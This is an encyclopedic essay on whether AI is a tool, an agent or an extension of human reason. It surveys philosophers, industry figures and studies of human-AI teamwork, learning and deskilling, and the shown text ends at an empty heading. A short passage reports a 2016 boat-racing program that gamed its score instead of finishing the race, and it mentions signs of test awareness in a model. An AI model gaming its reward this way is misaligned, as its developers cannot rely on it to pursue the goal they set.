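# Is AI a tool, an agent or an extension of human reason?

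## What is the dispute about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems for tasks that people do by thinking, such as writing, translating and planning. Historians, philosophers, engineers and company heads disagree about what kind of thing these systems are. Some regard AI as a tool, often one that extends human reason as writing, print and earlier computers did. Others regard it as an agent, the first technology that acts for itself. A third view is that large AI models are a cultural technology that, like a library, changes how people pass on and use what others know. Which view people hold affects where they look for danger and whom they hold responsible when AI causes harm.

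The best-known image of the second view comes from a speech the historian Yuval Noah Harari gave at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. In the speech, which The Christian Post's *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026) quotes at length, he said that a knife is a tool because the person holding it decides what to do with it, whereas AI is "a knife that can decide by itself" whether to make a salad or murder someone. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI can learn, change and make decisions without a person, which is a claim about behaviour that people can check. The second was that AI can think, if thinking means "putting words and other language tokens in order". Anyone who believes that thinking takes more than ordering words can reject this second reason without disputing any facts about the machines.

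He used to call AI a tool. In September 2023 he told a London audience that AI was "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself", unlike the atom bomb, since a human being decided to bomb Hiroshima (Fortune, 2023). His argument already centred on the power to decide, and he later concluded that nothing with that power should be called a tool.

Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School and visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, answered an earlier version of the claim, which Harari had made on *The Daily Show*. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, sorted public and academic opinion into three framings. Those who see AI as a competitor expect it to rival and displace people, and she put Harari among them. Those who see it as a collaborator credit both the person and the machine with agency. She objected that collaboration requires partners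 of similar status, each capable of intentional action and moral responsibility. Her own choice was AI as a tool, with a person who sets the goal and acts through the machine. To be an agent, on her account, is to act with forethought and intention and to regulate and reflect on one's own conduct, and machines currently cannot do this. (The Carlsberg Foundation funds her work on a book about human capabilities in the age of AI.)

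One weakness in Margaryan's sorting is that she ties the competitor framing to transhumanism, the movement to remake human beings through technology, even though Harari warns against the displacement that she thinks transhumanists take for granted. Her sorting also depends mostly on her definition of agency. Harari treats making decisions as enough for agency, while Margaryan also requires a mind that can reflect on its decisions, so they could observe the same behavior in a machine and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

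### How a language model becomes an AI agent

Most of the current argument concerns large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A large language model is a statistical model that predicts and produces text. It consists of a very long list of numbers and a fixed procedure for combining them. To train one, developers collect very large amounts of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. An untrained model has no basis for favouring "Paris" after "the capital of France is". The training software compares the model's output with the token that actually followed and adjusts the numbers very slightly to make that token more probable next time. It repeats this across an enormous number of passages. The trained model writes by adding one token to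 the text, then using the longer text as input to compute the next.

Engineers call this stage pretraining. It produces a system that continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question may be another question. So developers usually add post-training, where they adjust the numbers further, using examples of good answers or rewards for successful attempts, until the model follows instructions and completes tasks. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker NVIDIA, compared pretraining to preschool in a keynote transcribed in *NVIDIA at GTC October*. He said post-training then teaches skills such as breaking down a problem or writing code.

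In ordinary programming, by contrast, a programmer who writes tax software types in each rule, and if the total is wrong, she can trace the error to a line and correct it. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that people could lose control of AI. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, he told Mounk that when a chatbot threatens a reporter, its makers cannot find a line of code that causes the threat and disable it. They understand the process that tunes the numbers, but they don't fully understand how the tuned model produces language. Soares co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but his outline of the training process largely matches Huang's cheerful one. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a model, but far less than a programmer can trace in her own code.

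On its own, a model only returns text. An AI agent is a product in which developers run the model in a loop and connect it to other software. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to find out why a shop's payment page fails. The model produces a command as text, such as one to open a certain file. An ordinary program carries out the command and adds the file's contents to the text. The model runs again on this longer text and produces another command, perhaps to change the file and then run a test. If the test fails, the program adds the error message too, and the model's next command will probably be different. The loop stops when the model produces a final report or reaches a limit that the developers set.

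The numbers inside the model can stay the same throughout, so the same model can be a chat partner in one window and drive an AI agent in another. This qualifies Harari's remark that AI learns and changes by itself. In such a loop, the model's behaviour changes because the text changes, but the model itself usually changes only when developers train it again.

Products of this kind are recent. At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, the psychologist Gary Marcus warned senators about AutoGPT, an early example that had direct access to the internet and could write source code (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). In *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (2026), Jack Clark described returning from leave to Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded, and finding that some of his colleagues no longer wrote code. They started the company's model in Claude Code, a product for programmers, and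 spent their time managing its work and checking the results. This is a company's account of its own product, but it shows what the loop is for.

### The terms

A tool serves a purpose its user has chosen and does not select goals or actions of its own. An agent selects actions in pursuit of a goal and adjusts them to their effects. Philosophers dispute whether an agent also needs intentions or consciousness, so calling a product an "AI agent" does not settle whether it is an agent in their sense. Like a hammer, the coding agent with the broken payment page serves a purpose its user chose, but it selects the steps itself. Harari's knife would also choose the purpose. Much of the dispute moves from the claim that a system chooses its steps to the claim that it chooses its purpose, but evidence for the first is not enough to show the second.

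An extension of reason is a device or practice that helps people think better or further while the thinking remains theirs. Pencil and paper extend reason when someone uses them for long multiplication. Many tools don't extend reason (a hammer extends the arm), so showing that AI is a tool doesn't show that it extends anyone's reason. A chatbot can extend a person's reason when she uses it to find the gap in an argument she is working out, but not when she copies its conclusion without reading it.

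AI can cause harm through misuse or misalignment. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, as when a fraudster clones a voice to extract money from a family. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users want. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalled an example from 2016, when he worked at OpenAI. Researchers there were training a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for its score. The program found a barrel that gave points and kept steering the boat back to hit it, bouncing off walls and catching fire, and never finished the race. Nobody had intended this, and the behavior can be explained without assuming that the program was conscious or hostile.

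The idea of misalignment sounds absurd when applied to an ordinary tool. Willison (2025) quotes a passage in which Clark imagined Ford announcing that its cars might decide to run over crowds of people, and that this was "a long-term research challenge". A car with bad brakes is defective, but it does not pursue anything. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether an AI system can properly be said to pursue something.

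### Three claims in one sentence

"AI is a tool" can describe current systems, predict what future systems will be like, or prescribe how people ought to build and treat them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw this distinction for their own thesis in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They make all three claims, and hold that people can and should keep control of AI. Researchers can test the description by observing current systems, but the prediction depends on trends and on theories about what drives them, and the prescription depends partly on what people value.

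Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. In a 2026 lecture at Oxford, Clark accepted the description, at least in the loose everyday sense of "tool", but rejected the prediction and the prescription. He called AI "a tool that can help us think" about humanity's greatest challenges. He also said that continued success makes it more likely that "this tool itself becomes independent", and that AI may be able to build its own successor within two years. He argued that if progress continues as he expects, society cannot treat AI as a normal technology.

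Other combinations are just as coherent. Margaryan wrote that machines "currently" lack agency and that AI "should remain firmly under human control", a description and a prescription that leave open what AI will become. Someone might think that coding agents are already agents and conclude, for that reason, that developers ought to build something tamer. How dangerous AI is also doesn't follow from whether it is called a tool or an agent. Wisdom of Crowds' *Just How Worried Should We Be About AI?* summarises a debate in which the philosopher Henry Shevlin held that AI already has a kind of agency. One of his hosts granted only that AI systems are powerful tools, but still thought them capable of runaway failures.

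### Where the industry stands

The people who build and finance AI are as divided as the scholars. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that people should think of GPT-4, then the company's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature". He was answering a question about jobs, and he added that people have a great deal of control over how they use it. This reassurance suited OpenAI's commercial interest in selling GPT-4, and it described only that model at that time. In the same testimony, as Hendrix records it, Altman suggested that the government license and test models above a certain level of capability.

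Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, sat beside him and said that "AI is just a tool". She used this to argue for the opposite policy, in which Congress would regulate particular uses of AI but not the technology itself. The two witnesses described AI in nearly the same way and reached incompatible policies, so the description cannot have determined their conclusions.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further three weeks later, in June 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called AI "a computer program like any other" and added that people own and control it as they do any other technology. He dismissed the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity as "a profound category error", because AI is not a living being that evolution has primed for a struggle to survive. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) reproduces the passage. Andreessen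 has a clear interest in the matter, as a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's podcast discussed the essay in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), and one theme was why the free market should decide the future of AI.

His argument about evolution has some force against people who imagine a machine with an animal's drives. It does not apply to the boat, which had no such drives and still did something its makers did not want. A language model runs like any other program, but no programmer wrote the rules it uses to answer.

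Clark reversed Altman's use of "tool" and "creature". In the essay of 13 October 2025 he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and complained that some people were spending heavily to persuade the public that it was just a tool. His main evidence was that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed more signs of "situational awareness" in tests, sometimes behaving as though it knew what it was. He said his case did not depend on whether this came from real self-awareness or something like play-acting. "Creature" is therefore a claim about complexity and unpredictability, which a reader can accept without believing that AI is alive. Clark, too, has a product to sell, and in the same essay he praised the model as excellent at coding.

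Huang rejected the word "tool" two weeks later, on 28 October 2025, for an optimistic reason. "AI is not a tool. AI is work," he said at a conference in Washington, according to NVIDIA's live blog. He explained that Excel and Word are tools because people use them, whereas AI systems are workers that use tools themselves. One of his examples was Cursor, an AI product for programmers that operates a code editor. His distinction does not quite hold up, because he said moments later that every software engineer at NVIDIA uses Cursor, which would make it a tool too by his own criterion.

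Huang had noticed that such a product selects steps, though a worker who selects steps may still be doing what the employer wants. In the same remarks, according to *NVIDIA at GTC October*, he put the market for information-technology tools at about a trillion dollars and the world economy, which AI workers could enter, at a hundred trillion. NVIDIA sells the chips those workers would run on. A seller can evidently profit from either word, using "tool" to calm legislators and "worker" to excite investors. The speakers' interests are therefore a reason for caution about all of these statements, but they do not show which of them is true.

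Harari has since put the argument to Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026) presented their conversation on 18 November 2026. The magazine's site carries Microsoft's branding, and Harari has written bestselling books about the dangers he described. According to the Romanian news report *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI va veni fără a ucide o singură* (2026), Harari's greatest fear is a loss of understanding. He suggested that within five to twenty years AI could, without ever choosing to kill, develop systems of finance, government and science too complicated for any human being to follow. People would then be in the position of cows today, whose lives are governed by markets they cannot know exist. The editors presented the conversation as a discussion of whether far greater intelligence will help people understand themselves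 or make the world harder to comprehend. That depends on what happens to people's own reasoning when they rely on a machine.

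## When does a machine extend a person's reason?

People hoped to build an instrument for the mind long before computers existed. In the late 1670s the philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz planned a formal language with a symbol for each simple concept and fixed rules for combining the symbols. People could then check an argument as they check a sum, and two scholars who disagreed could calculate which of them was right. Leibniz expected the language to strengthen the mind more than lenses strengthen the eye. He never completed it. Under his plan, people would still do the hardest work of choosing the question and breaking their concepts down into simple ones, and the calculation would show only what followed.

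In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted machines to help before anyone had a well-formed question. He had recorded his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. When he compared six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he spent several hours converting the results to a common measure and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He had studied only himself and hoped he was not typical, but he concluded that machines could do most of this work better than people.

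In the partnership Licklider proposed, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle rare situations for which the program had no routine. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data and plot the graphs. Margaryan attributes this division of labour to "mechanically-extended man", but Licklider used that phrase for older systems in which a person supplied all the direction and the machine only extended an arm or an eye. He wanted the computer to be more like a colleague whose competence supplements one's own.

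Licklider also expected the human share of the work to shrink. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", he wrote, and machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much militarily important thinking alone before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about 15 years to use the partnership, though he allowed that it might be 10 or 500. He was forecasting how people and machines would divide the work during that period, so his account cannot serve as a lasting definition of what machines do.

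The engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) gave more weight to understanding in *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He defined augmenting a person's intellect as making that person better at approaching, comprehending and solving complex problems. He imagined an architect designing a building on a steep hillside with a computer as his "clerk". The architect enters the excavation into the design, moves the structure about five feet and views it from the road above. When he checks for sun glare, the computer calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect might not have managed that calculation himself, but he thought to ask about glare, and he will decide what to do about the window.

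Engelbart studied the whole system of a trained person with language, equipment and methods. Using these well also takes what he called the executive capability, the ability to plan, select and supervise the steps of a task. In his examples a person always exercises it, and he described the system's work as subject to human motivation, purpose and will. Unlike the architect's clerk, the coding agent that repairs a payment page has taken over part of this capability, because it chooses which file to open and when to run a test.

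### Otto's notebook

Engelbart treated a person and her equipment as one system because this helped engineers to improve it. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further and claimed that some of the equipment can be part of the mind. One example in their 1998 paper, *The extended mind*, comes from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Players take about a second to rotate a shape in their heads but only about 0.3 seconds to rotate it on the screen with a button, and they often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argued that if something in the world does what we would readily call thinking had it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking, which philosophers call the parity principle. In a 2008 version, quoted by Wheeler, Clark added that the object counts only "for that time", so a device can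 be part of someone's thinking during one task but not the next.

Clark and Chalmers extended the argument to beliefs with the story of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. If a twin of Otto's had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would walk to 51st Street. On their view, the two men would hold different beliefs although nothing inside their skins differed.

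Clark and Chalmers think four features make the case convincing. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he gets information from it easily, and he automatically endorses what he finds. He also consciously accepted each entry earlier, which is why it is there. They were less sure that a belief requires this last feature. They thought most people's use of the Internet would probably lack several of these features.

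Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, the best-known critics of the thesis, objected that its defenders confuse what affects thinking with what is part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature of the room, but nobody concludes that the bending extends into the room. Likewise, a notebook could influence Otto's thinking all day without being part of it. They added that ink marks mean something only because people agree on how to read them, whereas thoughts have meaning without any such agreement. Andy Clark replied that he had never claimed that coupling a notebook to a person makes the notebook think. A single neuron does not think either, he argued, and what matters is whether a component plays the right part in a system that does. This answers the thermostat objection but leaves open what the right part is. The parity principle cannot settle that, because a sceptic can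 apply it in reverse and deny that a process resembling the use of a notebook would count as memory even inside the skull.

The dispute about AI can proceed without settling whether a device can be part of a person's mind. Otto uses his notebook to reach the museum whether or not it is part of his mind, and on either theory a device can help someone think further while the thinking remains hers. Later defenders of the extended mind also no longer require a device to work as the brain does. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), a paper about delusions that people form with chatbots, describes a "second wave" of theorists who hold that a tool can complement the brain instead, and cites Menary and Sutton for this view. So a language model need not resemble a brain to extend a person's thinking, and the delusions show that the extended thinking need not be good.

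Clark and Chalmers allowed that other people, such as a waiter who remembers one's favourite meals, a secretary or an accountant, could also hold some of one's beliefs. An accountant is an agent, so something can extend one person's mind and be an agent in its own right. Writers who treat "extension" and "agent" as rival answers assume a contrast that is not part of the best-known theory of extension.

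### Trusting the notebook

A chatbot on a phone is at least as available as Otto's notebook, and as easy to consult. But Otto trusts his notebook without fact-checking it, while people ought to check what a language model produces. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that a person who uses a model well does not meet the condition of automatic endorsement, so she has consulted the model rather than extended her mind with it. It instead uses the term "AI extenders", which Hernández-Orallo and Vold introduced in 2019, for systems that enlarge what people can do without requiring automatic endorsement. Unlike a notebook, such a system is adaptive and capable, so its user may lose the skill it extends or come to depend on it, and someone could manipulate her through it.

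Taken strictly, the condition has the odd result that a careless user who believes whatever the chatbot produces is more like Otto than a careful user is. Most of the oddity disappears if the person must also have accepted the information earlier, a requirement Clark and Chalmers were unsure about. Otto accepted each entry before he wrote it down, whereas a chatbot's answer is new to the person who asked for it. If she studies the answer, agrees with it and copies it into her notes, the notes can work for her as Otto's do for him.

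A company can also alter or withdraw a model overnight, while a notebook stays as its owner left it. Clark and Chalmers answered the worry about temporary loss by pointing out that people lose the use of their memories when they sleep or get drunk. They had no firm answer to tampering, and left open whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook. They suggested that interfering with a person's surroundings might sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

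In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Andy Clark applied the theory to current AI systems. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argues that these systems can in principle function as parts of a person's cognition, provided she practises "extended cognitive hygiene", critical habits that ensure the thinking she hands over improves her own rather than degrading it. Clark thus keeps the 1998 theory of when a device belongs to a mind, but adds advice on which devices to let in and no longer accepts Otto's unquestioning trust.

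In some uses of AI, it is hard to tell whose thought the result is. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a category between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend into her surroundings. A writer who accepts a program's ending for her half-finished sentence may find that it expresses what she means, although she did not have it in mind when she began.

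### What stays behind when the device is gone

David Krakauer, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, classifies artifacts by what their users can do without them. A complementary artifact helps people develop a skill that they keep when they stop using it. For example, people who practise on an abacus for long enough can calculate by picturing the beads. A competitive artifact, such as a calculator, replaces the skill. Without the calculator, its user is no better at arithmetic than before, and may be worse for lack of practice. *Doom Researching* similarly distinguishes augmentation, which preserves or builds a researcher's own capacity, from substitution.

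Krakauer's question differs from the one Clark and Chalmers asked. They took a drop in performance when a device is removed as a sign that the device is a real extension, and they thought a calculator that is always at hand could be part of a person's basic mental equipment. A competitive artifact can therefore extend reason. An engineer who designs a bridge with a calculator may lose her skill at arithmetic, but the design is still her reasoning because she knows which numbers to multiply and why, and she would notice if the result called for an impossibly thick beam.

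People who rely on a language model may lose the skill they need to judge its answers. Experiments have begun to measure such losses. Without that skill, people cannot tell whether the model is helping them think or misleading them. The risk depends largely on how they use the model, since the same chatbot can give a pupil algebra exercises or solve them for him.

### Does a human origin make AI an extension?

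In *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* (Microsoft Research, 2026), Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Harald Wiltsche, a philosopher at Linköping University, argue that AI presupposes human intelligence and extends it. They start from the work of Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. As people walk around a cup, its appearance keeps changing, yet they experience a single cup. Language puts such stable things and their properties into words, so human writing carries a structure that began in experience. A language model learns how the words relate and continues the patterns. They think this explains why models can write coherently about so many subjects, and also why they produce falsehoods, since a model only extends text, without the experience that corrects people's beliefs.

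Archer also argues in *AI is Not Artificial* that AI is "not beyond our understanding or control" because it presupposes human intelligence. Two Vatican departments had described AI in a similar way in *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note of January 2025, which calls AI a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. "Product" is a safer word than "extension" because people make many products, such as furniture, that extend nobody's reason. The Vatican's description can therefore be true whatever AI does to the thinking of those who use it.

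AI has human origins, but it does not follow that humans control it. A child learns to speak from her parents, and her thinking builds on theirs. Yet by the time she is fifteen, nobody would call her reasoning an extension of theirs or think that they control it. Similarly, a company starts from its founders' plans but can later do things that none of them wanted.

Archer could fairly answer that a child has her own experience of the world and a language model has none, but this moves the argument from where models come from to what they lack, which is an empirical question. When a coding agent runs a test and gets an error message, something outside the model has corrected its work, if only in a limited way. Archer and Wiltsche also see a structural boundary in the failure of models to combine concepts in new ways. In *Language, maths, and code extend the human mind out into the world*,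 their essay for general readers, they mention models that cannot reliably count the objects in a simple picture. Developers have often overcome such failures, and only those that persist as models improve would be evidence of a boundary.

The meaning of "extend" also shifts in the argument. On Archer and Wiltsche's account, AI extends human intelligence roughly as a sequel extends a novel, by carrying its patterns further. Engelbart's clerk extended the intellect of the architect using it. A model can extend human intelligence in the first sense even while its user thinks less than before. According to the introduction to Wiltsche and Archer's essay, structures of thought "take on a life of their own" once they exist outside the organisms that produced them. If that is right, people could lose control of AI even though it originated in human thought.

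Similar accounts of AI's origins have led to different views of what it is. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas also doubts that AI is artificial, but he does so because he thinks brains are literally computers, according to Harvard Gazette's *artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025). In an interview published by the Poggio Lab at MIT, he argues that language models are real intelligence, not an imitation of it. The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli traces AI to human cooperation, the division of labour and culture at large, which brings him closer to those who regard models as a cultural technology.

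### Where delegation begins

The conditions are easier to judge in particular uses. Suppose a student has written a proof and asks a model to look for gaps. The model flags line six for dividing by a quantity that could be zero. She checks the line, agrees and repairs the proof. She does not trust the model automatically, so on a strict reading of the 1998 conditions it is not part of her mind. Yet the thinking remains hers. The parity principle supports this, since everyone would count the doubt as part of her thinking if it had occurred to her unprompted. She also keeps all the tasks that Licklider gave to people. If the model had objected to a sound line, she could have worked out that the objection was wrong.

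Another student asks the model for a proof and hands it in unread. If he does this every day, he has reliable access, easy access and automatic trust, the three conditions Clark and Chalmers were surest of. But he has never accepted the proof's steps, because he does not know what they are. He may gain a true belief about the theorem, as he might from an encyclopedia, but no reasoning of his own supports it. The bridge engineer also accepts her calculator's multiplication unchecked, but she follows the argument in which it is one step, while the student does not follow any of the argument he hands in.

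Suppose a manager gives an AI agent a week to find out why customers are leaving and propose a remedy. She has chosen the purpose, but the agent picks the records to examine, drops some explanations and decides when it has enough evidence. It forms the hypotheses and judges most of the results, tasks Licklider reserved for people, and it exercises Engelbart's executive capability. She has delegated the work, much as if she had hired a consultant, and that may be sensible. Because the agent selects its own actions, it is not a tool in the strict sense either, even if it never departs from her purpose.

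She can take back some of the reasoning, for example by asking why the agent ruled out price as a cause, looking at the figures it relied on and comparing them with what she knows of her customers. The agent's work then becomes material for her own thinking, which wouldn't happen if she only approved the last page of its report.

A machine extends a person's reason only while she can follow and correct the steps her conclusion depends on. Past that point she relies on the machine's track record, as a patient relies on a doctor's, and the reasoning is not hers even if she set the goal. The boundary is gradual, and two people who give the same model the same problem can fall on different sides of it if one understands more of the answer. AI therefore extends human reason in some uses but not in others. Longer tasks make it harder to stay within the boundary, because the user has to read more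 to follow the machine's steps, and she usually delegated the task to avoid that work.

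## Do people reason better with AI?

If AI extends people's reason, researchers should be able to measure the effect. A person with AI should do better than either she or the AI would alone, and she should still be able to judge whether its answers are right. People can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A student who copies a correct proof from an AI gets a better mark than she would have earned herself, but she has not learned to recognise a bad proof. Another student who works through an AI's hints may finish no sooner than her classmates and still be better at spotting a gap in a proof the following week.

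Researchers test performance by comparing people with AI, people without it and the AI alone on the same task. They include the AI alone because people with AI could outperform those without it just by copying its answers. Researchers test judgement by taking the AI away, or making it give wrong answers, and seeing how well people do.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation, which puts different tasks on one scale. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

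The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In these tasks, the combination of human and AI fell 0.27 short of the better of the two alone. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the combination came out 0.19 ahead. With only 34 results, that gain could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

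Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better to begin with. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI alone identified fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people alone with 55 per cent, and people using the AI with 69 per cent. In a matching experiment on photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. If they are right, people will improve on the AI's results in fewer tasks as models get better, unless people also get better at noticing the models' mistakes.

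The pooled experiments are a limited test of the extension view. About 85 per cent of the results came from decision tasks, and most of the experiments predate the wide use of chatbots. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out any task that a person and an AI can do together but neither can do alone, such as the one Engelbart's architect and his clerk were doing when they checked the window for glare. Doing worse than the AI on a narrow task, as the bridge engineer would do worse than her calculator at multiplication, counts against the extension view only if that task is all the person was trying to do.

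### Trials in hospitals and a laboratory

Medicine has some of the best trials of AI assistance. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on doctors who use AI for diagnosis and found the strongest benefits where the software looks for something in an image. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, mammogram readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual practice of having two people read each scan. AI support also cut the reading work by 44 per cent. The trial shows that the software helped the readers, but it didn't test AI alone, so it can't show how much the readers contributed.

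The results were less encouraging when doctors had to work out a diagnosis from a written case. In the only randomised trial of this kind that Sánchez found, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and doctors without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors either disregarded good advice or didn't know how to get it, and the scores don't show which. A newer model than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, would not have solved this problem, because the doctors already had access to better answers than they gave.

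Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested newer models on practical work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, a skill that worries biosecurity experts. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

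The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four of the 77 participants with language models did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it is weak evidence that the models made no difference. Participants with models did slightly better on four of the five tasks, and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more of them succeeded. Hong and colleagues estimated afterwards that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

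The models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used them first requested materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question, which fits the pattern in the bird and hotel experiments. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The trial cannot show what novices could do with current models, because the newest ones it used came out in August 2025.

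Creative work does not always go better with AI either. *GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education* describes a course in which trainee teachers prepared for class either with generative AI or by reading. Those who prepared by reading later designed better lessons. The study was quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result. Even so, the result is a reason to put little weight on the small creative gain in the earlier experiments.

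### What pupils learn when a chatbot helps

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested how pupils perform once AI help is removed. Their randomised experiment involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty mathematics classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. One group practised with a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, another with a tutor version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and a third without AI. All the pupils then took a test on their own.

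Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems in mathematics than those without AI, but scored 17 per cent worse on the test, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. Pupils with the tutor solved 127 per cent more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who had practised alone. Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to how much pupils had learned. Bastani and colleagues think that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch" and so missed the practice they needed. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that pupils who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned.

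The experiment's main weakness is that it was short. It covered four 90-minute sessions, as PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* notes, in one subject at one school. Over a year, pupils might learn to use a chatbot better, or they might fall further behind. The test also measured whether pupils could solve problems, not whether they could judge a chatbot's solutions, though a pupil who cannot solve an equation would find it hard to notice when a chatbot gets it wrong.

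### Whether experts lose their skill

Trained professionals who use AI could lose a skill they already have, rather than fail to gain one as the Turkish pupils did. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. They compared 795 from before the centres introduced AI with 648 from afterwards, when the doctors were using it regularly in other examinations. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

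This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did not find the same effect in a later Norwegian trial. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, they followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the share barely changed: it was 28.3 per cent before they used the software, 26.7 per cent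 with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjusting for which doctor performed each examination, the researchers found no significant difference between the less experienced doctors' results before and after they used the software.

The Norwegian trial is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish study. It included only thirteen doctors, and three of the less experienced ones performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The two teams also counted different things. A doctor who had stopped noticing very small growths would look worse in the Polish figures and unchanged in the Norwegian ones. Experienced doctors may lose skill, but nobody has yet established that they do. Both studies measure how well doctors spot things, which is only a small part of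 what people mean by reasoning.

### When the AI is wrong

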